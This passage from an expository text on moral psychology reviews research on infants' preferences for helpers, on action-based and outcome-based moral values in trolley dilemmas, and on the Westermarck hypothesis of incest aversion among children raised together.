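Permission can also change more than the rule. If mock interrogations are a unit's official policy, people may assume that a recruit who joins has accepted them, and the policy suggests that they serve a purpose. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza made a similar argument in their 2009 reply. They repeated the study with some changes and asked people to explain their answers. When people saw a harm as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights, they mostly said it was wrong whatever the authorities decided. On this view, Turiel's claim holds for unjust harm but not for harm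 in general.

Another reply, from the philosopher Victor Kumar, is that moral judgements only tend to have Turiel's features, so a few exceptions don't disprove the distinction. That is reasonable if the exceptions are few. But in 2015 Daniel Fessler and colleagues found that people in seven societies judged harmful acts less severely when the acts happened long ago or far away, which suggests that exceptions are common among adults. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, goes further and doubts that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement.

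### Helpers and hinderers: what infants prefer

A child might find it easier to learn that hitting is wrong if she already disliked people who harm others. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested infants for such a preference in 2007. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the climber had no eyes and didn't move by itself.

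Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the infants just liked bouncing, because the climber bounced happily when it reached the top. In their version, infants chose the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill instead of the top. Hamlin replied that their climber didn't look up the hill as the original one had, so the infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

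Other replications also had mixed results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, acknowledges some failed replications but cites a 2018 meta-analysis that found a significant preference for helpful characters, and 13 supporting studies since then. A count of supporting studies can mislead if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no preference.

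ManyBabies 4, a project that Hamlin helped to lead, avoided this problem by registering its plan in advance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 remained after exclusions. Among those who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. In a comparison condition with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up, which didn't differ reliably from chance either.

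Critics can reasonably conclude that the original effect was a fluke or is much smaller than the 26 out of 28 infants in the first study suggested. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* quotes Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, accepting this as one possibility but warning against jumping to that conclusion. The laboratories showed videos instead of a live puppet show, and infants may follow videos less well. That could explain the result, but it would also mean the preference is too fragile to show up under fairly ordinary conditions.

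Supporters can point to a newer study, in which Hamlin and her colleagues found that five-day-old babies looked longer at scenes of helping than at scenes of hindering. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn about either, so this would be better evidence of an innate bias than anything a six-month-old does. But looking longer at a scene isn't the same as choosing a helpful character, and no large group of laboratories has repeated the study. In *Episode 32* of the podcast *It's Innate*, Hamlin also discusses her recent difficulty reproducing classic findings in the laboratory but not online.

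Even an infant who firmly prefers helpers may not have a moral rule against hindering. The infant may not think that the hinderer did wrong, or that hindering would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it.

### What the teacher's disapproval leaves open

A child can learn from a scolding that an adult objects to what someone has just done, but not whether the objection comes from the adult's own taste, the school's rules or a principle that would apply anywhere. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* gives the example of a child whose mother tells him to clean his room. He may not know whether people in general ought to be tidy or whether she just likes it that way.

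In 1985, Smetana tested how preschoolers tell moral rules from conventions. She described acts with nonsense words, so that the children could judge them only by the circumstances she mentioned. If an act hurt another child, they judged it much as they judged hitting. If they were told only that adults forbade it in a particular place, they judged it more like a breach of convention. An adult's disapproval therefore determines only part of what a child learns, and the victim's reaction can determine much of the rest.

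Children's existing beliefs about their society matter too. American preschoolers usually think that a teacher can let pupils use her first name. When Mordecai Nisan questioned children in traditional Arab villages in Israel in 1987, they treated using a teacher's first name much as Turiel's theory says children treat moral offences. The village children may have seen adults enforce respect for elders more strictly and in more places, and so had different evidence from the American children. Or they may have believed that disrespect harms a teacher. Nisan's results don't show which explanation is right.

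A child who refuses to hit someone even with the teacher's permission has learned more than the teacher's approval and disapproval could teach her, and most teachers would be pleased. But Turiel's questions measure only what she thinks about the rule, not whether she wants to follow it. In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a child who steals another child's sweets. Even four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong, but most expected the thief to feel happy because he now had the sweets. Most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad.

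## Harm and moral dilemmas: how outcomes train adult moral preferences

Young children may expect a thief to feel happy, but most adults find it unpleasant to hurt someone. They can find the same actions unpleasant even when they know that nobody will be hurt.

### A fake gun and a rubber knife

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, asked volunteers to carry out five pretend attacks. They hit a man's shin (a plastic pipe) with a hammer, smashed his hand (made of rubber) with a rock, fired a metal replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a baby doll against a table. Before each attack, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and would harm nobody. The volunteers then held the weapon for a minute and thought about what they were going to do.

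A second group watched someone else carry out the attacks. A third made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf. There were 108 volunteers in all. The researchers measured how far their blood vessels constricted, which tends to increase under threat. The table gives the average change in resistance to blood flow from its resting level:

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
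|---|---|---|
| Carried out pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Made harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

The volunteers who were to attack the man reacted more strongly than the others, even before the first attack. If they had been upset only because they imagined a victim in pain, watching should have upset people about as much. Cushman and his colleagues conclude that people are averse to the action itself, as well as to its result.

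The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers lost the physiological measurements of 33 people to faults and errors. People who carried out the attacks also didn't report feeling any worse afterwards than those who watched, so the evidence for a special aversion to acting depends on one physiological measure. Pointing a gun at a stranger may also be more embarrassing than watching, which could explain the difference on that measure.

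The experiment resembles a devaluation test because it removed the harm that normally follows from shooting someone, but the aversion remained. Yet only one volunteer refused to perform any of the acts. The others' choices suggest at most a weak preference against pretend violence, which the experimenter's request outweighed.

In two studies, people with stronger bodily reactions were somewhat less willing to approve of harming one person to save several (correlations of about −0.3). But the volunteers who had just carried out the attacks judged such dilemmas much as the other groups did. The correlations might therefore reflect a general sensitivity to stress, especially since the first study measured reactions to mental arithmetic.

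Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Fiery Cushman found better evidence of a link in surveys. They asked people how upset they would be by doing something harmless that looks harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by seeing someone else get hurt, such as a footballer breaking his leg. People who found the harmless acts more upsetting were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Distress at seeing injuries predicted their judgements weakly or not at all.

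### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

Two psychologists independently proposed that moral aversions come from the two kinds of choice found in experiments on reward. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, argues that some acts seem wrong because a person has stored a negative value for the act itself, and others because she works out that they will lead to something bad. "I must tell George the truth because lying is wrong" expresses the first kind of value, and "if I deceive George it will hurt him" expresses the second. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, makes much the same proposal and adds a third influence, a reflex that holds people back from anything that seems likely to end badly.

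They were revising an earlier theory by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who had contrasted emotion with controlled reasoning. Cushman points out that each side of a moral conflict needs both. Knowing that five is more than one won't move people to act unless they also care about the five, and people can't react emotionally to pushing someone unless they recognise what a push is. The theories have since moved closer together. Greene and Young (2020) also treat systems that represent the value of actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking, and they note that none of the brain systems involved has so far been found to be specific to morality.

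On this account, each time a child pushes someone, sees them cry and gets told off, the value she has stored for pushing falls. By adulthood she can dislike pushing people without thinking of tears or punishment. The training signals were the victim's distress and the adult's anger, but she learned an aversion to the act that usually came before them.

Harvard students have presumably never shot anyone, so their aversion to a replica gun can't come from experience. They could have learned it from films or from what people told them. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps showed in 2004 that people sweat at a signal for an electric shock even if they have only watched someone else receive the shock or been told that it would come. Crockett suggests that people can also train their stored values by imagining an act's consequences. None of this proves that the aversion is learned, because an innate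 reluctance to attack people at close quarters would have produced the same result in the laboratory.

### The trolley, the footbridge and the trapdoor

Philosophers have long discussed a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, she is standing on a footbridge beside a large man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch, and most disapprove of pushing, though each act kills one person and saves five.

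A person who works out the outcomes should favour acting in both versions. The stored values differ, because pushing people has usually led to trouble, while flipping switches usually turns on a light. Crockett treats each system as casting a vote. The votes add up to a total, and the higher the total, the more likely the person is to approve:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/2))

Suppose each life counts as 1 and pushing someone has a stored value of −6:

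| | Flip the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Value from working out the outcomes | +4 | +4 |
| Stored value of the action | 0 | −6 |
| Total | +4 | −2 |
| Probability of approving | 88% | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same person can give opposite answers without miscounting the lives. With these numbers, saving enough lives would outweigh the aversion. If pushing the man saved fifty people, the total would be +43.

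In a third version, the bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the large man, and his body stops the trolley. In experiments that Greene and others published in 2009, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man and 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor. The physical act of pushing therefore matters a good deal, but people still judge using the trapdoor to be worse than diverting the trolley onto the side track, although both involve only a switch.

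The difference between harming someone as a means and harming him as a side effect still needs explaining. Diverting the trolley onto the side track would save the five even if the man weren't there, whereas the trapdoor saves them only because his body stops the trolley. Cushman explains the difference by proposing that steps in a plan can carry stored value, as movements do. A person using the side track only has to adopt the step "divert the trolley", but a person using the trapdoor has to adopt "harm this man", and plans containing that step have usually turned out badly.

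Crockett's explanation is that people tend, by reflex, to stop thinking through a plan when they reach something horrible, so they give less weight to whatever comes after it. Suppose they halve the weight of the man's death and of everything that depends on it. On the side track, the five are saved whether or not he dies, so acting is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on his death, so acting is worth only (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

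Comparing people with different upbringings should help tell the two explanations apart. If Cushman is right, people who grew up where deliberate harm was often rewarded should care less about whether a death is a means to an end. If Crockett is right, upbringing should affect this concern less, because the reflex is fixed.

Stored values may also help explain why most people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. The brain seems to learn "don't do this" more readily than "it is good to do nothing", so harmful acts can trigger an aversion that harmful omissions often can't. Cushman cites a brain-imaging study in which people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions involved in deliberate control, a pattern that did not appear for harmful acts. Nichols attributes the distinction to the examples of rule-breaking that children hear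 about, and both explanations could be right.

A weakness of the theory is that it doesn't specify what counts as the action. If people condemn pushing more than opening a trapdoor, the stored value can be assigned to the push, and if they also condemn the trapdoor, it can be assigned to a step in the plan. The theory can therefore fit many results after the fact. Cushman does make one firmer prediction, which he left for others to test. He expects people to think it worse to push a man with their hands than with their backside, because harmful pushes are usually done with the hands.

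An aversion to typically harmful acts can also be absent when it is needed. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing an order to torture someone feels like signing anything else, and pressing a button that releases a bomb feels like pressing any other button. People learned from victims' distress to dislike the acts that usually cause it at close range, so they may feel much less aversion to signing an order that does far more harm.

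### Thirteen dilemmas and their consequences

If outcomes train moral preferences in childhood, they might still do so in adults. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) tested this in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, with 2,328 participants in four experiments. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other, as when a lie would do more good than the truth. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma.

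People who saw rule-breaking for the greater good turn out well did more of it, and those who saw it turn out badly relied more on rules. Models fitted to their choices suggest that many of them learned how far to trust rules or cost-benefit reasoning in general, not just that a particular act was a bad idea. The researchers call this metacognitive learning. For example, a person whose well-meant lie had backfired might then be more reluctant to break a promise in an unrelated dilemma.

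The learning carried over to decisions about donating real money and to people's moral convictions outside the experiment. An earlier version of the work, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung et al., 2023), found that the learning also affected answers to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire on questions such as whether it is right to harm one person to help many. Participants who had only learned how to do well in the researchers' invented world would have had no reason to answer the questionnaire differently.

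Maier and his colleagues conclude that differences between people's moral outlooks may be surprisingly malleable. That seems fair about what can change, but a donation or a questionnaire shows only that the learning spread to other decisions, not that it would last for years. The consequences were also much clearer than in ordinary life, where a person who tells a kind lie may never find out whether the truth would have been better.

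The participants must already have cared about the outcomes to learn from them. Someone indifferent to whether strangers live or die has no reason to abandon an approach that kills them. The participants learned a way of making decisions that seemed to bring about results they already wanted.

### A runaway wagon, 125 times

Participants could have learned to trust cost-benefit reasoning by storing a value for the approach itself or by learning what it tends to cause. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) separated these two possibilities by having 130 people make the same decision 125 times.

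In each trial, a wagon full of pathogens and explosives ran towards a junction. On the left track, it might fall into a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that would kill roughly two of them. On the right track, which the railway had closed, it might kill one colleague. The rule about closed tracks and the rule against killing both favoured the left track, while cost-benefit reasoning favoured the right. On either track, there was a chance that nobody would be hurt, and this chance drifted up and down during the experiment.

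In 30 per cent of cases, the computer sent the wagon down the track the participant had not chosen, and announced the error. Suppose someone chooses the closed track, the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir by mistake, and nobody is hurt. If she relies on stored value, she learns that her choice worked and repeats it. Someone who plans has more reason to choose the reservoir next time, because she has learned that it is safer than she thought.

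The researchers expressed the planner's calculation as

value of choosing the closed track = 0.7 × V(closed track) + 0.3 × V(reservoir)

with the two weights exchanged for choosing the reservoir. V is how well things have gone when the wagon went that way. If both start at zero, a good outcome counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the mistaken trip to the reservoir raises V(reservoir) to 0.2. For the planner, choosing the reservoir is now worth 0.14 and choosing the closed track 0.06. For the person who relies on stored value, choosing the closed track is worth 0.2 and choosing the reservoir is still worth nothing.

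The table shows how often participants repeated their previous choice:

| What happened to the wagon | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It went where they sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| It went the other way by mistake | 88.6% | 88.7% |

If people had relied only on stored value, they would have repeated successful choices just as much after a mistake, whereas planning alone would have reversed the pattern. The results fell between these predictions, as expected if people used both and the two effects roughly cancelled out after a mistake. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, planning had an average weight of 45 per cent, and most people seemed to use some of each.

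However, people who ignored whatever followed a computer error would have produced much the same averages, since they would have learned nothing from those trials. And because the dilemma never changed, participants may have learned about the reservoir and the closed track, or even just which key to press, rather than about rules and cost-benefit reasoning. The effect of any one outcome was also small, since even when the wagon went where people had sent it, a bad result made them only about three percentage points less likely to repeat their choice.

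The balance may depend on who could be hurt. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found that people relied more on stored value when learning to avoid harming someone else than when learning to avoid harming themselves. This fits the idea that children acquire automatic aversions to acts that hurt others, though the learning happened within one experiment.

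### Other people's choices and strangers' welfare

Few people ever have to choose between one life and five, so most of what people know about such choices comes from others. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman (2025) extend the work on learned strategies, arguing that social learning helps determine which approach people take to a moral problem. Learning from others is safer than learning from one's own disasters, but someone who hears only about the white lies that went wrong will come to distrust white lies more than they deserve.

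Experience might also teach people whose welfare to care about. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) propose in *A computational theory of learning moral weights* that people give each person or group a moral weight, meaning how much its welfare counts in their decisions. In this theory, a stranger's weight rises when considering their interests turns out better than expected and falls when it turns out worse.

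They tested the idea with simulated people, some living in a market economy that rewarded cooperating with strangers and others in an economy that rewarded exploiting them. The simulations reproduced the observed variation between small-scale societies in the dictator game, in which a player may give part of a sum of money to someone else. They also reproduced the variation between 188 Italian municipalities in how often people returned lost letters.

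If the theory is right, the preference clearly diverges from the signal that trained it. A trader who learns to consider strangers because doing so is profitable may go on to share money in a game, or post a stranger's letter, when he gains nothing by it. But the simulations show only that this kind of learning can produce the patterns. Market societies also tend to differ from others in their religions, laws and schools, any of which could make people more generous to strangers.

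### Can trained intuitions be trusted?

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes. He compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. Automatic settings are quick and work well for common scenes, but fail in conditions their designers didn't anticipate. Moral intuitions are shaped by evolution, culture and personal experience. Greene argues that intuition is very unlikely to be right about a problem that is new to all three, such as climate change, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning in these cases.

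The footbridge dilemma seems to support his view. An aversion to pushing people is useful in a playground, where pushing someone hardly ever prevents a greater harm. On the footbridge, pushing one person to his death would save five others. If the aversion is only a stored value, the push will still feel wrong, because the aversion doesn't depend on how many lives the push would save.

Peter Railton replied in the same year, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, that this underestimates intuition. The brain systems behind feelings of attraction and unease store old verdicts, but they also track probabilities and risks, compare possible outcomes and keep learning, mostly without a person's awareness. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a moral intuition may likewise contain more information than the person can express. In Haidt's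 story about the brother and sister, Railton argues, people may sense that the pair took a serious risk with their relationship, and a reckless act can be wrong even if it luckily causes no harm.

The reluctance to push can be defended in a similar way. In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people trusted someone more if that person refused to sacrifice one life for several. Unease about pushing may partly reflect a sound judgement about what kind of person is safe to be around. If so, the intuition would be a good guide to people in general, though not necessarily to whether pushing is right when five workers would otherwise die.

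In a 2010 article, Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels questioned the other half of Greene's argument, that calculation would do better. They pointed out that a cost-benefit analysis is reliable only if a person knows all the options, how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. Trolley stories supply these facts. In real life, a person who pushes a man off a bridge can't be sure that the man's body will stop a trolley, and someone who often misjudges consequences may do less harm by keeping to a rule. This objection is strongest in the unfamiliar situations where Greene distrusts intuition, since people are likely to predict outcomes poorly there too.

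Thinking harder doesn't reliably make people weigh consequences. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which some participants thought about their reasons before judging dilemmas. Reflection made them more sensitive to moral norms, but more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment.

The learning experiments partly support both sides. People in Maier's study adjusted to consequences within 13 choices, showing the flexibility Railton describes, but they adjusted to whatever consequences the researchers had arranged. An intuition can be only as good as the feedback that trained it, and hardly anyone gets feedback on rare or large-scale decisions. A nurse soon finds out whether her patient got worse, but a minister who closes schools in an epidemic never sees what would have happened had they stayed open.

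### Pinecones, seeds and a piglet

Greene's argument is strongest if automatic reactions come from stored values, which change only through further experience. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, tested that assumption in three experiments with 2,572 people in total.

Earlier research seemed to show that automatic preferences persist when the outcomes that trained them change. People learned that one invented social group led to a shape that earned points and another group led to a shape that lost them. When the researchers swapped what the shapes did, people's automatic preference for the first group did not change. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated this study and found that participants also considered the first group morally better. The swap gave them no reason to revise that opinion, so their automatic preference might have reflected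 a considered judgement of character.

The next two experiments avoided the problem by using objects. Participants tried to fatten a piglet by putting either pinecones or seeds into a machine. One fuel produced the food or water that the piglet needed and made it grow, and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, some people learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Others learned that food and water now had the opposite effects. Either change made the other fuel the better choice, but nobody could use the fuels again before the test.

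One test measured how quickly people could sort pictures of each fuel together with good or bad words. The other flashed a picture of a fuel for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to rate an abstract painting that followed. Higher scores mean a stronger automatic preference for the fuel that had first made the piglet grow:

| What participants learned | Sorting test | Painting test |
|---|---|---|
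| Nothing had changed | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| The smallest piglet would win | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Food and water had swapped effects | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The preference between the fuels fell by over 40 per cent in the sorting test and almost disappeared in the painting test, although people had no new experience of using them. A stored value should not have changed without such experience, so automatic reactions can take account of what a person has worked out. Melnikoff and Kurdi criticise researchers who infer that people avoid harming others automatically from the fact that they learn to do so through stored value, because how someone learned a preference doesn't settle whether it operates automatically.

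The result could mean that people can work out consequences automatically, or that they mentally rehearse the new facts and so retrain their stored values without acting, as Crockett had suggested for moral aversions. Under the second explanation, stored values could still produce every automatic reaction, but they would be much less rigid than Greene's camera settings.

A mild liking for pinecones after 20 rounds of a game is easier to change than an aversion to violence built up since childhood. The volunteers with the replica gun knew it couldn't hurt anyone, but their blood vessels still constricted. They had known this for only a few minutes, though, and an actor who has fired the same prop every night for a year might react differently.

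## Marriage between people raised together: an aversion learned from a cue to kinship

People could learn an aversion to violence from a victim's tears or an adult's anger. Most people are also repelled by the idea of sex with a brother or sister, but hardly any of them learned this from a bad experience of it. In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, proposed that children who live closely together from an early age grow up sexually averse to each other, whether or not they are related.

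The aversion could have evolved because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Through most of human history, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so selection could have favoured people who lost sexual interest in their childhood companions. Sigmund Freud thought instead that incestuous desire comes first and societies need a taboo to suppress it. Most social scientists rejected Westermarck's idea until the 1960s. Westermarck also thought that the aversion gave rise to the taboo, which could be false even if the aversion is real.

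The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce such an aversion, because no reward or punishment follows from living with another child. A child also can't learn by trial and error which signs identify a sibling, because she would already have to know who her siblings were to check them. If Westermarck was right, the cue must be built in, much as rats are predisposed to associate illness with a taste, and experience only determines which people it applies to. Testing this requires people who grew up together without being related.

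### Brides adopted in childhood

Until the middle of the twentieth century, families in Taiwan could marry off a son in two ways. In a major marriage, he usually met his bride on their wedding day. In a minor marriage, his parents adopted a girl, often a baby whom his mother nursed, and raised her to be his wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied both kinds for over forty years, using household registers that the Japanese colonial government began in 1905.

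In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf reports on more than 20,000 marriages. Women in minor marriages whose husbands' families had adopted them early had 40 per cent lower fertility than women in major marriages, and were three times as likely to divorce. According to relatives and neighbours he asked about 551 women, those who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair.

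The age at which the girl met her future husband made a large difference. The table gives births per 1,000 years of marriage for women aged 15 to 45. The last column also treats divorce as a sign of aversion, by subtracting five births for each one:

| Bride's age when she met her future husband | Births | Births, adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
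| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

Critics have suggested other reasons why minor marriages went badly. Gregory Leavitt pointed out that families often treated adopted girls harshly, which may have made them resent the son, and that neighbours ridiculed these marriages. Ridicule doesn't easily explain the pattern in the table, because it should have affected a bride adopted at nine as much as one adopted at birth. Harsh treatment might, since a girl who arrived earlier endured more of it.

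Wolf's data include a partial test of this. In about 5 per cent of minor marriages, the family adopted the girl before the boy was born. Fertility in these marriages was almost as low as in those where the girl was the baby when the two met (193 against 180). If years of harsh treatment were the cause, fertility should have risen with the girl's age at adoption, but it did not. Wolf concluded that the effect depends on the younger partner's age when the two meet. But there were few such marriages, and a woman several years older than her husband may have married late, which could itself reduce her fertility.

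Dwight Read raised a more serious objection, that the couple may simply have been horrified at having to break the incest taboo. They had grown up as brother and sister, and their parents told them otherwise only shortly before they were to consummate the marriage. The taboo could also explain the effect of age, because a girl who arrived at nine would remember another family and know that the boy wasn't her brother.

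### Kibbutz peer groups

In Israel's kibbutzim (rural communes), most children born before the 1980s lived in a children's house with a group of about their own age and saw their parents for only a few hours each afternoon. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher published an analysis of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up this way. He calculated that about 4 per cent of the marriages, or some 110, should have been between members of the same group. He found 14, and none of those couples had been together for the whole of their first six years.

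Shepher concluded that childhood contact up to the age of six produces the aversion, but the 14 marriages don't establish the age that precisely. Luo (2011) points out in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* that 12 of the couples had come together only after the age of three, so the same data would equally support a limit of three years.

The calculation is also in dispute. John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985, taking account of the other partners available, and found that the number of marriages within groups was close to the number expected by chance. Most young people left for military service before they married, and there they met many potential partners. Marriage records are therefore weak evidence of whom they had desired at sixteen.

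### Two cues to kinship

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) looked for the aversion in ordinary families. It proposes that people unconsciously estimate how closely they are related to everyone they know well, using two cues. One is seeing their own mother care for a newborn. The other is how many years they lived with the person while growing up. Younger siblings have to rely on the second cue because they weren't yet born when their older siblings were newborns. The estimate should make people more willing to help a sibling and less willing to have sex with one.

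The researchers tested this with questionnaires completed by more than 600 people, most of them young adults. They measured altruism by asking how many favours people had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They measured aversion by asking how disgusting people would find sexual contact with a sibling. They also asked people to rank sex and marriage between a brother and sister among 19 offences, from most to least wrong.

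Among people without the maternal cue, those who had lived with a sibling longer scored higher on every measure. People with the cue showed high altruism and aversion regardless of how long they had lived with the sibling. In 128 pairs of a participant and a younger sibling, the maternal cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, which fell to 0.22 after adjustment for years together. The correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after adjustment for the maternal cue.

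Even among people who believed that their sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more altruistic toward them and more averse to sex with them. Overall, years of living together predicted most of the measures better than beliefs about kinship did.

Moral disapproval of incest increased only with the years people had spent with a sibling of the opposite sex. This pattern would not be expected if the link arose because stable or religious families keep siblings together for longer and also teach stricter morals. Some other results are less secure. The moral judgements of older siblings came from only 30 people. The maternal cue was counted as present if someone had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that they had the same mother, but participants weren't asked whether they remembered their mother caring for the baby. The measure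 therefore partly reflects a belief about kinship, though it still predicted altruism after the researchers adjusted for such beliefs.

The two cues might explain a puzzle in Wolf's data. The husband's age when the girl arrived made no difference unless he was at least eight years older than her, as if only her feelings mattered. But Wolf doubted that wives with so little power could have kept their husbands away, so the men must have felt the aversion too. A boy who saw his mother nursing a baby girl would have had the stronger cue whether he was two or six, but he would not have had it for a girl who arrived at five. The girl's age at adoption could therefore have affected both spouses' feelings.

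### Attraction within the group

Shepher had inferred people's feelings from their marriages. For *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up with the same kibbutz group from birth to at least age six, and asked them directly about their feelings. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one member of the group, and another fifth remembered moderate attraction. Most of the rest described indifference, and only two people, both women, reported aversion.

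Few interviewees acted on the attraction, and only three had had full consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Shor and Simchai explain this by group cohesion. A romance could divide a small group whose members couldn't leave, and anyone who was rejected would have to keep living beside the person who had rejected them. Half of the interviewees mentioned not wanting to harm the group. People from close-knit groups were also much less likely to report attraction. However, the descriptions of the groups and the reports of attraction came from the same interviews, and Shor and Simchai also expected romances to weaken groups.

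The relationships that did occur began when the group had broken up or was about to. One woman had been attracted to a classmate at 18, but they became lovers only after military service, when he visited her in New York, and the relationship ended in Israel. An aversion to him should have persisted in New York, where she no longer needed to protect the group. These cases are too few to settle the matter, and people who felt a real aversion would have had no such relationships to report.

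Adults' disapproval may also have discouraged romances. Several researchers before Shepher had reported that kibbutz adults opposed sex between adolescents, especially within the same group. Shepher claimed that parents favoured marriages within the group, but his only evidence was a parent's joke.

The interviews are good evidence against a universal aversion, but much weaker evidence against a reduction in attraction. Interviewees had about six groupmates of the opposite sex on average, and attraction to any one of them counted. Suppose that teenagers are normally attracted to one in four of the people they know of the opposite sex, and that growing up together halves this to one in eight. The share attracted to at least one of six would fall only from 82 per cent to 55 per cent:

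- without the reduction: 1 − (3/4)⁶ = 0.82
- with the reduction: 1 − (7/8)⁶ = 0.55

The rates of one in four and one in eight are invented, but they show that Shor and Simchai's figure of 53 per cent is compatible with a large effect. To measure the effect, Shor and Simchai would have had to ask the same people about others they hadn't grown up with.

### Replies and later tests

Alexandra Maryanski and colleagues replied that many of the younger interviewees had not had a traditional kibbutz childhood, because by the 1970s some children slept at their parents' homes. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answered that they had excluded such people. They accepted that growing up together probably reduces attraction, perhaps through habituation (loss of interest in what is familiar), and denied only that it produces aversion by itself.

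In 2012, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel published a survey of 49 people from kibbutzim. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with for longer. The participants also thought sex between siblings was far more wrong than sex between classmates, rating them an average of 3.8 and 8.9 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong).

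Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, argues that this contradicts Westermarck, because kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. The maternal cue could resolve the contradiction, since a child's mother did not look after the other babies in the group. But Shor doubts that children often saw their mother look after their baby siblings either, because the babies lived in a different children's house. Children might have seen enough of this care during afternoons at home, but the incest taboo is a simpler explanation.

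Cues other than living together could produce some of the same results. Smith (2007), in *Interrogating the Westermarck Hypothesis*, suggests that infants may treat as kin anyone their mother treats as kin, or anyone who resembles her. The first suggestion fits the Taiwanese brides well, because the same woman had often nursed both partners. Under either suggestion, children would still learn from a cue without reward, but the cue would be the mother's behavior or a person's resemblance to her.

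Later studies of siblings have supported parts of the theory. Luo analysed survey answers from 322 Chinese students who had one sibling, of the opposite sex. Luo predicted that a small age gap would increase aversion only in men without the maternal cue, who were mostly younger brothers. Among these 75 men, those within three years of their sister's age were more disturbed by a story about incest (an average score of 9.9 against 7.2). The other men and the women showed no such difference. *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* compared students who reported sexual contact with a sibling to similar students who did not. Attempted or completed intercourse was linked to spending more than a year apart before the age of six, but sharing a bedroom or seeing each other naked made no difference. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding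 Aversion* did not find the expected effect of having lived with a sibling of the other sex.

### How secure is the case?

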